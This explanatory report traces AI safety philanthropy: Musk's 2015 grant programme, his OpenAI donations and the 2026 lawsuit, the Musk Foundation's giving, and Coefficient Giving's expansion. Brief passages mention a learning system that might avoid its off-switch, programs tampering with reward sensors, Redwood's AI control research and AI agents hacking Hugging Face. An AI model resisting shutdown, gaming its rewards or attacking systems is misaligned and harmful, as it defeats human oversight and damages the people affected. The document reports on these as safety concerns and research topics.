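The panel also funded people who disagreed with MIRI's methods. An AI that rewrites its own code should know that the new version will be safe, and MIRI hoped the AI could prove this mathematically. But the logician Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent system of proof powerful enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the AI has difficulty proving that a successor that reasons by the same rules is safe. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to program and test some partial solutions. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, received $196,650 for an alternative. He argued that proofs depend on unrealistic assumptions about the world, and proposed an AI that changes itself in small, reversible steps and keeps the changes that pass tests.

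All three machine ethics grants went to computer scientists. Vincent Conitzer at Duke University received $200,000 to build a system that makes plausible moral judgments. AI systems usually judged an action by its consequences alone, whereas people also consider rights, promises, motives and family roles. His team planned to find such factors in moral philosophy and surveys, and use machine learning to estimate how much weight people give them.

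Some of the money paid for work on law and war. Asaro, at the New School in New York, received $116,974 to work out who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm that its makers could not have predicted. Heather Roff, a political scientist at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study what "meaningful human control" over AI-driven weapons would require. Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, received $180,000 for three workshops, which he wanted to hold because he thought researchers in the many disciplines working on safe machines were often unaware of one another.

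Bostrom received $1.5 million for FHI's joint centre with Cambridge on AI strategy. This was by far the largest grant, and the most that the institute had said it would give to one centre. The call for proposals was for centres on AI policy and forecasting, but this one also did technical work. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a team of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts.

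### Did philosophers or computer scientists do better?

Computer scientists won 62% of the grants and 54% of the money. Philosophers won 16% of the grants but a third of the money, almost entirely because of the funding for Bostrom's centre. Excluding his centre, the average philosopher received about $137,000 and the average computer scientist about $157,000.

It is hard to say whether the panel favoured either group, because the institute did not publish rejected applicants' fields. The institute had expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. The first three rows of the table, which contain nearly all the technical work, add up to 57%. Conferences and education received less than half their expected share.

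This was a large change from what earlier donors had funded. MIRI and FHI accounted for all the spending in Farquhar's estimate for 2014, while MIRI and Bostrom's centre together received 27% of the money in Musk's programme.

Sorting the grants by the lead researcher's field also leaves out some of the people who did the work. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong was one of Conitzer's co-authors, and the philosopher Paula Boddington wrote the papers that the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists under Michael Wooldridge's $125,000 grant for a code of ethics for AI researchers. Conversely, one of the best-known results from Bostrom's grant was technical. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind worked out how to stop a learning system from adapting to interruptions. For example, if people often switch off a robot when it goes outside, it might learn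 to stay indoors or to avoid the switch. Their method makes the system learn as if the interruptions would never happen again.

The people Musk funded included Dietterich, then president of the main American association for AI, and Francesca Rossi, president of the field's largest international conference body. In March 2018 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not AI researchers. That described these grantees poorly, but Etzioni was talking about people who worried about superintelligence, and a researcher could take money to verify software without sharing Musk's fears. Etzioni may have been right that people with those fears were still a minority among AI scientists.

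Personal connections may have mattered more than academic discipline. Thirteen of the 37 lead researchers appear in the photograph of the Puerto Rico conference, and their grants came to $3.3 million, about half the total. Russell, Rossi and Bart Selman had been on its scientific organising committee. This does not show that the panel was biased, since the institute had invited people already interested in the problem, several of them leaders in their fields. Open Philanthropy, which had representatives at the final meeting, thought the panel judged proposals on quality and did not unduly favour established academics or existing AI safety groups.

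### Why there was so little deep learning

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was already transforming AI in 2015. But only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network, that of Fuxin Li's project at Georgia Tech on predicting when such a network will be wrong. Open Philanthropy also noticed the shortage of deep learning projects. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds, and its staff suspected that small budgets and long proposals had driven them away, but never had a chance to ask them.

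The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) also ruled out paying for expensive computing facilities. This was probably a smaller obstacle than salaries, since a university group could still do useful experiments in 2015 with a few graphics cards. Technology companies were hiring deep learning researchers at several times academic pay, and a grant of $130,000 over three years, roughly the median for a project, would not have kept one at a university.

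The call itself may have had some influence. Its examples of computer science topics were verification, validity, security and control. It described verification as proving that a system has certain formal properties. People who wrote proofs about software could see at once how their work fitted, but in 2015 it was much less obvious what a safety project on neural networks would look like.

### What Coefficient Giving found in 2017

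Coefficient Giving reviewed the programme in April 2017, a year and a half after the projects began. The Future of Life Institute had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The workshop total included events that grantees only attended, and the institute counted 15 that the grants had paid for.

About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding bar when Coefficient Giving decided to contribute, so they probably would not have been funded without its money. The panel might still have funded some of them by cutting other grants. Six of the eight had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

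Dewey, who had helped run the competition and later joined Coefficient Giving, thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine more were unlikely to have happened without the grants and were good enough that Coefficient Giving might have funded them itself. But he doubted that it would have wanted to fund any of the six projects on policy and strategy, and he thought that eight grants to people in effective altruism had paid for work they would probably have done in some form anyway. Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and had low confidence in these judgments.

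The reviewers were surprised by how cheap many of the projects were. Some ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers expected one graduate student to cost. Grants this small could pay for part of someone's time but could hardly create a new research group.

They had also become more worried about relabelling, in which academics describe a project as AI safety but do research they would have done anyway. The institute had anticipated this. In its instructions, it called the practice "fishing for money" and said it would neither fund nor renew such projects. But relabelling is difficult to detect from the results. For example, Stefano Ermon's team at Stanford published a paper on using hash functions for probabilistic inference, which the institute listed as safety research because the method could help provide formal guarantees about what a system will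 do. That is a fair reason, but nobody could tell from the paper whether the grant had changed what the team worked on. Open Philanthropy named no projects and did not estimate how common relabelling was.

Some benefits may have come from outside the grants. A programme director at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include similar language in a call for proposals under its Robust Intelligence programme, which made public money available for some of the same questions. This is probably the best evidence that the institute's campaign changed what others funded, though the letter may deserve more credit than Musk's money.

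Lempel concluded that taking part had been worth the money Coefficient Giving paid, but he was less sure it had been worth the large amount of time he spent on it.

### The 2018 round and some later careers

The institute held a second, smaller competition in 2018. Musk's money paid for ten grants worth $2 million, as Conn (2018) reported in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. The new round concentrated on artificial general intelligence, which means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million. Fewer than 6% won a grant, compared with about 12% in 2015. The two rounds used at most $8 million of Musk's $10 million, and the lists of grants do not show what happened to the rest.

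Most of the ten projects were technical, as the abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* show. Several tried to teach machines by having them observe or work with people. One tested a newer idea of Christiano's, in which a person supervises an AI with help from earlier versions of it. The person splits a hard question into small parts, the earlier versions answer them, and this slow but capable team trains the next version. No AI was good enough to test the idea properly in 2018, so people answered the small questions instead. Two other grants dealt with politics. One studied how governments might verify agreements on AI, and the other used game theory to model a race between developers tempted to skip safety precautions.

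Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, in 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student, received $88,050, mainly for a summer programme. He also used the grant to support a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2016. He advised Coefficient Giving on AI safety and later became a professor at Berkeley. Bostrom's institute kept growing for some years but closed in 2024.

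Russell's grant led to the largest sum, $5,555,550 over five years, which Open Philanthropy recommended when he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. The money was to support the center and was about 16 times what he had received from Musk's programme.

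## What came of Musk's gifts to OpenAI and his later giving?

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, almost four times what he had pledged to the Future of Life Institute. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. He also sued OpenAI, accusing its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose, but a California court dismissed the case in May 2026 because he had sued too late. His foundation now has about $16 billion, but its clearest gift to an AI safety group since 2015 was $4 million.

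### The $38 million

Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever. He later testified that he had wanted a non-profit "counterpoint" to DeepMind, which he considered secretive and driven by profit.

The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, and Inside Philanthropy described OpenAI as a "$1 billion research center". Musk's $38 million was less than 4% of the amount pledged. It is unclear how much he had promised, but Altman told the court in 2026 that Musk had "not come through on his promises", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

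Musk raised the question of control before he gave any money. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) quotes text messages from 2015 in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years and Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." Musk did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction. A few weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" non-profit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

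The messages show that Musk cared about OpenAI's structure, but it is less clear what he got in return. In the passages Law360 quotes, Altman described a plan but did not say that OpenAI would remain a non-profit forever or give the money back if it changed.

Only part of the $38 million can count as funding for AI safety research, because OpenAI's main business was building AI. Still, OpenAI did some influential early safety work, including the boat-racing experiment.

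### Why Musk left

By 2017 the founders thought OpenAI would need billions of dollars, and they disagreed about how to raise the money. One option was a for-profit company that would fund the non-profit. They argued over whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of such a company.

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk and his co-founders gave the court different accounts of what happened next. Musk said he left because the others had decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman said that he demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla. Altman added that they had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control artificial general intelligence.

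Musk's own account suggests that he did not object to profit on principle, since he complained about the size of his share. But Brockman also had to explain an awkward journal entry, in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

Musk's direct donations ended in 2017. He resigned from the board in February 2018, saying he would keep paying OpenAI's rent and support it "in spirit". In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that at first capped investors' profits. Microsoft started investing the same year and eventually put in $13 billion.

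### The trial in Oakland

Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024, and his main claim was breach of charitable trust. If a donor gives money for a specific charitable purpose, the recipient may have a legal duty to use it for that purpose. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had violated this duty by moving OpenAI's staff and technology into a company, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping them.

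OpenAI's non-profit still owned about a quarter of the company, but Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this arrangement to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, which would go to charity rather than to him (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure. One of his expert witnesses traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

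OpenAI answered that nobody had promised Musk it would always be a non-profit, and that he knew this. According to The Decoder (2026), its lawyers said his gifts came without conditions and were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. They also argued that the non-profit had benefited greatly from the change, because its stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion. In their view, Musk was suing to hurt a competitor after failing to take control of OpenAI himself.

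The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of trust, so his claim had to date from about August 2021 or later. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating in 2017, that it had spent his money long before he sued, and that the for-profit arm had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to drop the cap on profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss the case before trial because the two sides disagreed about these facts, and she left them for a jury to decide.

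The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims the same day, including those against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

The jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had made a charitable promise or broken one.

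Both sides exaggerated after the verdict. Musk called it a "calendar technicality", though the jurors had heard his explanation for the delay and must have rejected it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, went well beyond the verdict when he said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "not facts" and that OpenAI was driven by its mission.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. The judge suggested that he would find it difficult to win, because the jury had decided a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn such decisions. In a different case, Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of inducing a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets. A judge in San Francisco found that xAI had not shown this, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*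 (2026). xAI has appealed, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July.

The Oakland trial also settled nothing about AI safety. Each side accused the other of caring too little about it, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence on the subject. When some jurors asked about it, she would not let the lawyers answer.

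### What the Musk Foundation has paid for

Musk makes many of his charitable gifts through the Musk Foundation. The foundation's website lists five interests, including the "development of safe artificial intelligence to benefit humanity", according to Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*. American private foundations must publish their grants in annual tax returns, so anyone can check how much the foundation has given to this cause.

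In 2021 the foundation gave $4 million to the Future of Life Institute, or 2.5% of its grants that year, according to the tax return Alexander (2022) examined in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*. The institute also works on risks from biotechnology, so some of the money may not have gone to work on AI. Around that time, several recipients were dealing mainly with Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player involved in effective altruism, but Alexander saw few obvious signs that the movement had influenced Musk's giving.

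Later grants went mostly to The Foundation, a charity Musk set up to run a school in Texas. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| Year | All grants | To Musk's school charity | To AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 160 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | Unclear | Nearly 100 | None among the main gifts |
| 2023 | 236.6 | 137.1 | None listed |
| 2024 | 474.3 | 370.0 | None listed |
| 2025 | Nearly 400 | About 310 | None reported |

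The figures for 2022 come from Fortune (2023), which names World Central Kitchen and Khan Academy among the other recipients. For 2023, the Musk Foundation's *Form 990-PF* lists $54 million for a carbon-removal prize and many small grants to schools near Musk's rocket base. The foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* shows that in 2024 the school charity received 37 times what Musk had pledged for AI safety in 2015. 观察者网's *马斯克捐了4亿美元，3.1亿进了自家* (2026), citing Bloomberg's reading of the return, reports that most of the remaining money in 2025 went to the Memphis area, where xAI has a data centre.

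The foundation's returns don't show where all of its money ended up. In 2023 and 2024 it gave $60 million to Fidelity Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds get the tax deduction immediately and recommend charities later, and the public usually can't tell whose account a grant came from. If even a tenth of the $60 million reached AI safety groups, that would exceed the 2021 grant. The foundation's largest gift in 2016, $37.8 million, also went to a donor-advised fund, according to InfluenceWatch. The amount is close to Musk's total for OpenAI, but that could be a coincidence.

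Some of the stated purposes are also vague. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $1.5 million in 2024 to "support research programs", which could cover almost any research. Musk can also give money without using his foundation, so $4 million is a minimum for his support of AI safety groups other than OpenAI after 2015. Still, a donor who wanted to build up a research field would have little reason to hide the gifts, and no major group in the field is known to depend on him.

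One reason may be that nobody at the foundation has the job of finding researchers. Its three unpaid directors are Musk, the head of his family office, and an employee of that office. Musk spends about an hour a week on the foundation. He did not need grant-making staff in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute did that work for him, and he could use an intermediary again.

The foundation also has a more pressing reason to give, because it must pay out about 5% of its assets each year, with a year's grace. At the end of 2024 it was $394 million behind, and its grants in 2025 were just about enough to catch up. A large payment to Musk's own school charity meets the requirement with very little work. The Economist's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026) ranks the foundation as the fifth-largest private one in the United States and criticises it for revealing almost nothing about its activities.

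### Donor or rival?

Musk launched xAI in 2023. During the trial, with the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers called the case "a gigantic irony". Musk was warning about the dangers of OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit company in the same business.

xAI does some safety work of its own. In 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of its models, including misuse and loss of human control. It is unclear how much the company spends on this. Whatever the amount, a company that tests its own products is not doing the same thing as a donor who pays independent researchers, because it can choose the questions and decide what to publish.

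Musk's admirers can reasonably say that he did more than anyone else to bring academics into AI safety. His 2015 gift let computer scientists apply for money to study the subject before Coefficient Giving had made any large grants in the field. Even his donations to OpenAI may eventually help, since its non-profit has promised part of its fortune to reducing the risks of AI.

A less generous view is that Musk has always been more interested in who builds advanced AI than in research on making it safe. He gave OpenAI $38 million, compared with at most $14 million for the Future of Life Institute. He meant OpenAI to compete with Google, tried to gain control of it, and started another competitor after he left. If competition makes companies less careful, as many safety researchers fear, he may have increased the danger both times.

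Musk might not see any conflict between the two. According to The Economist, he regards his businesses as his main contribution to humanity, and someone who distrusts every other developer could sincerely believe that the safest course is to build AI himself. But outside researchers would still need grants. Musk's importance as a funder of AI safety research comes almost entirely from the 2015 competition, and other donors have paid for most of the field's growth since then.

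## How did one foundation become the largest funder?

In 2015 Coefficient Giving added $1.2 million to the grant competition started with Musk's money. In 2026 it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, far more than any other funder. Its older grant write-ups appear under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

The largest funder is only loosely a foundation. Its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, chose not to hire staff for their own foundation, Good Ventures, and instead worked with GiveWell to build a separate research team. According to Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna says they always meant other donors to use the team too.

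### Why it chose AI

The staff compare causes by three tests common among effective altruists, which Coefficient Giving (2025) calls importance, neglectedness and tractability. Tractability means how much additional money could achieve. Lead poisoning does well on all three tests. It causes about as many deaths as malaria but attracted less than 1% as much funding, and after Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

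AI was much harder to score because the machines that might do harm did not exist, so there were no victims to count. The staff began by asking why mainstream computer scientists had paid so little attention to the arguments about risk, then paused their investigation when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference. By the end of the conference, they were convinced that the problem was important, but they were no longer sure it was neglected because Musk had just promised $10 million.

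The grant competition settled that doubt, because it attracted more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. In September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) announced that AI had become a higher priority and acknowledged that the long investigation of the $1.2 million grant had delayed the search for a biosecurity specialist. Open Philanthropy tried out Daniel Dewey for the new AI work and then hired him full time, according to Good Ventures.

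Karnofsky made the fullest case for the decision in 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated at least a 10% chance that someone would develop "transformative AI" within 20 years, by which he meant AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the results to be mostly good, but thought that misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe. Musk was by then busy with OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of that size who was focused on the risks.

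His biggest reservation had been tractability, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and early research on it could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because researchers had found problems they could already study. For example, a program that learns by earning rewards might learn to tamper with the sensor that records them instead of doing its task. He also argued that grants would get more technically trained people thinking about AI risk, which would help even if their first projects weren't useful.

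That last argument is true, but a funder could use it to defend almost any grant in a young field. Karnofsky seems to have seen the problem, since he added that the approach would work best if the people he funded did good and plausibly useful research.

He also worried about being in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. To test his views, he and his colleagues asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside their circle, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably made opposition look weaker than it was.

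### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving accepts many failures in the hope of a few very large successes, an approach it calls "hits-based giving". In 2016, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. To calculate expected value, a funder multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

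In a hypothetical example, a foundation can give $1 million to either of two research teams. The first has an 80% chance of preventing 10 serious accidents, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8 accidents prevented. The second has a 5% chance of preventing 400 and will otherwise achieve nothing, so its expected value is 0.05 × 400 = 20. A hits-based funder chooses the second team, knowing that the money will probably be wasted.

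The risk is lower for a funder who can afford many such bets. If the foundation backs 20 teams like the second one, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, which leaves a 36% chance that the foundation spends $20 million and prevents nothing.

The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the second team's real chance is 1%, its expected value is only 4, and the first team is the better choice. The answer also changes if the project could do harm. Suppose the second team also has a 5% chance of causing 500 accidents. Its expected value is then 20 − 25 = −5, and the foundation would do better to keep its money.

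Coefficient Giving acknowledges both problems in *Hits-Based Giving*. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and its staff consider how much damage a badly misguided project could do. They also forecast each grant's odds of success and check the forecasts later.

As evidence for the approach, Coefficient Giving cites past successes such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the birth control pill. But people remember these gifts because they worked, and a fair test would also count the long shots that failed. Coefficient Giving does name some of its own disappointments, including malaria research that has not yet saved lives. None of the successes or failures it describes is an AI safety grant, perhaps because it is too early to know which of those grants have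 succeeded.

### The main grants

Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 5.6 over five years | Launch of an academic centre | Computer science |
| 2016 | MIRI | 0.5 | General support | Mathematics and logic |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | 30 over three years | General support, with a board seat | Machine learning |
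| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2.0 | Reserves and new staff | Philosophy |
| October 2017 | MIRI | 3.75 over three years | General support | Mathematics and logic |
| 2018 | FHI | 12.3 over three years | AI, biosecurity and long-run strategy | Philosophy and several others |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | 55 over five years | Launch of a think tank | Security policy |
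| 2026 | Resolution | 160 | New alignment research organisation | Computer science |
| 2026 | Redwood Research | More than 70 over two years | Expansion | Machine learning |
| 2026 | Jacob Tsimerman's institute | 10 at first | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety | Mathematics |

Seven of the eight researchers named in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) were computer scientists, and the eighth was a psychologist. Open Philanthropy's staff had been studying how donors built other academic fields, and had the impression that new university centres often played a part. They hoped that one at Berkeley would make safety a normal part of machine learning. They estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. A renewal in 2021 added $12 million, according to Good Ventures'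 *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

The work of MIRI's mathematicians and logicians was much harder to judge. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed MIRI's recent papers, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research programme. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions.

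Open Philanthropy's staff decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year but still recommended $500,000, because they were unsure of their verdict and thought MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem so early. In 2017 an outstanding machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The review did much to persuade Open Philanthropy to raise its support to $1.25 million a year. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a better case that MIRI might produce something extremely valuable. Hits-based giving is meant to back such chances, though here it also gave one enthusiastic reviewer a lot of influence.

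In *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy praised Bostrom's originality and his colleagues' "philosophical sophistication". It had reservations about FHI's limited technical skill in machine learning and about how little guidance Bostrom gave junior researchers. The staff were pleased that some recent recruits knew machine learning. Philosophers were still well funded in these years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy committed more than twice as much to FHI as it had in its first grant to Berkeley, though some of the money was for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists eight grants totaling about $20 million.

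The $55 million for a new security think tank at Georgetown was slightly more than the six earlier grants in the table combined. Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' advanced research office, led the think tank, according to Open Philanthropy (2019). Luke Muehlhauser, who had defended MIRI against Karnofsky's criticism in 2012, evaluated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

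By 2026 the largest sums were going to people who run experiments on AI models or develop methods for making them safe. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, is a computer scientist who previously worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. Redwood Research studies "AI control", ways to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. In July OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse how a swarm of AI agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, could reasonably call that support a success. Coefficient Giving also renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, with $68 million over three years.

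### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI first asked Coefficient Giving for money for safety research. Coefficient Giving's staff proposed a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on anything. The total was almost as much as Musk's $38 million. Under the proposal, Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance. The money was a donation, so Coefficient Giving received no shares.

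Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the staff made the grant mainly for the chance to shape OpenAI's approach to safety, though they thought the money would probably do some good by itself. They thought that if someone developed transformative AI sooner than expected, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than a group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage work on alignment and policy.

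The write-up also disclosed unusually close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Coefficient Giving on technical questions, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It was right to publish this, but disclosure did not remove the conflict of interest. The staff had relied largely on technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, when they concluded that OpenAI was one of the two leading laboratories of its kind.

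It is also unclear what difference the grant made. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed the question with Karnofsky saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. The commenter thought OpenAI would more likely have run short of money sooner and so set up its for-profit arm before 2019, in which case the grant slightly delayed its shift to a commercial business. Another reader wondered whether, without the grant, OpenAI would have achieved enough to attract Microsoft's first $1 billion before its money ran out. If not, the grant helped build one of the companies whose products safety researchers now worry about.

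The board seat is even harder to assess, because outsiders don't know what Karnofsky said in meetings or what OpenAI would have done without him. He was a director when OpenAI created its for-profit arm. By the standards of hits-based giving, the seat was a bet with a large possible benefit and a large possible harm, and nobody has shown which was greater.

### How staff decide on a grant now

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The 2026 total should exceed $1 billion. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Many of these grants last several years, so recipients will spend much of the money after 2026.

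Coefficient Giving's staff find projects by looking for gaps in the field, talking to groups they already fund, and sometimes recruiting a founder for an organisation that does not yet exist. Outsiders can apply to a few open calls, mostly for training and events. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving added Project Tailwind, which invites people to start new AI safety organisations. It offers between $200,000 for an early idea and more than $200 million for a large expansion, according to Manifund.

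One staff member then investigates the proposal, examining the team's record and plans, considering the best and worst plausible results, and estimating the odds of success. Senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to the staff who know the subject best. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

The process can be quick. Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, got his first $10 million approved 12 days after he first spoke with the staff.

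Coefficient Giving is hurrying for two main reasons. Its head of AI grantmaking thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, in which case money that reaches researchers later could be useless. The staff also expect many new donors and want organisations to be large enough to spend the extra money well when it comes, since recruiting and planning take time however much money is available.

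### More money than grantmakers

According to the same post, "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time". Karnofsky had already written in 2016, when the AI programme was a tiny fraction of its present size, that senior staff time was scarcer than money.

Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking teams. If they commit $1 billion in 2026, they will average about $23 million each. Grants take time to find and investigate, and new grantmakers need training from colleagues who are already busy. Coefficient Giving has responded partly by making larger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

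But in mid-October, about a month after the post appeared, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open jobs. That doesn't prove the shortage was exaggerated, because the organization may have just filled its vacancies, or its managers may have had no time to train anyone else. It was also still accepting general expressions of interest. But the lack of openings suggests that advertising more jobs would not be enough to solve the problem.

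Another solution is to let other people choose which projects to fund. In 2026 Moskovitz also put money into grant rounds run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators mostly work part-time.

### Objections to fast, large grants

The obvious objection is that the staff will make more mistakes. They spent months reviewing MIRI before recommending $500,000, but approved 20 times as much for Tsimerman in under two weeks. He was easier to assess in one respect, since nobody doubts his mathematical ability. But a great mathematician may not run an institute well, and it is uncertain how much his colleagues can contribute to AI safety.

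In 2016 Karnofsky advised consulting widely and reflecting a good deal before any major grant, because well-meant work on AI could easily do harm. He was thinking partly of publicity that might provoke bad regulation or turn AI researchers against AI safety. It is also much harder for a funder to withdraw from an organisation that has hired dozens of people with its encouragement than to stop a mistaken grant for a few laptops and salaries.

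Large grants can also make a group dependent on its funder. In explaining its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy noted that a group that gets most of its money from one funder may become accountable mainly to that funder. The funder then has to choose between giving advice that nobody else balances and leaving the group with almost no accountability. Many smaller grantees, unlike OpenAI, had no other donors.

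Coefficient Giving now encourages its best grantees to ask for more money, including for higher salaries. This may help them keep staff who could earn far more at an AI company, but it also makes hiring harder for small groups that recruit from the same pool without a large funder. Coefficient Giving says it puts results before the amount it gives and still rejects many good proposals.

The case for making grants quickly is stronger than it may look, because slow investigations have drawbacks too. GiveWell, for example, regretted the time it spent on the 2015 grant. Speed makes most sense for renewals such as Redwood's, where the funder's staff have years of experience with the people and their work. It is riskier for a new organisation like Resolution, which had little record as an institution when it received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date. If transformative AI turns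 out to be decades away, a few more months of checking would have done little harm.

### A new name and other people's money

In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director explains that the old name, Open Philanthropy, had stopped fitting. "Open" referred to an interest in many causes and to unusual transparency. In the early years the staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but they stopped as the organisation grew. Outsiders also confused the organisation with better-known ones, or assumed it was just another name for Good Ventures. In mathematics a coefficient multiplies the value beside it, and the new name is meant to suggest that the staff multiply the effect of a donor's money.

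More practically, each of its programmes became a fund that other donors could join. The new website lists featured grants separately for each fund, instead of in one central database. By November 2026 Manifund could not find the Resolution, Redwood or Tsimerman grants in Coefficient Giving's public records, although Coefficient Giving had announced all three elsewhere. In 2016, by contrast, it had published anonymised copies of the outside reviews behind a $500,000 grant.

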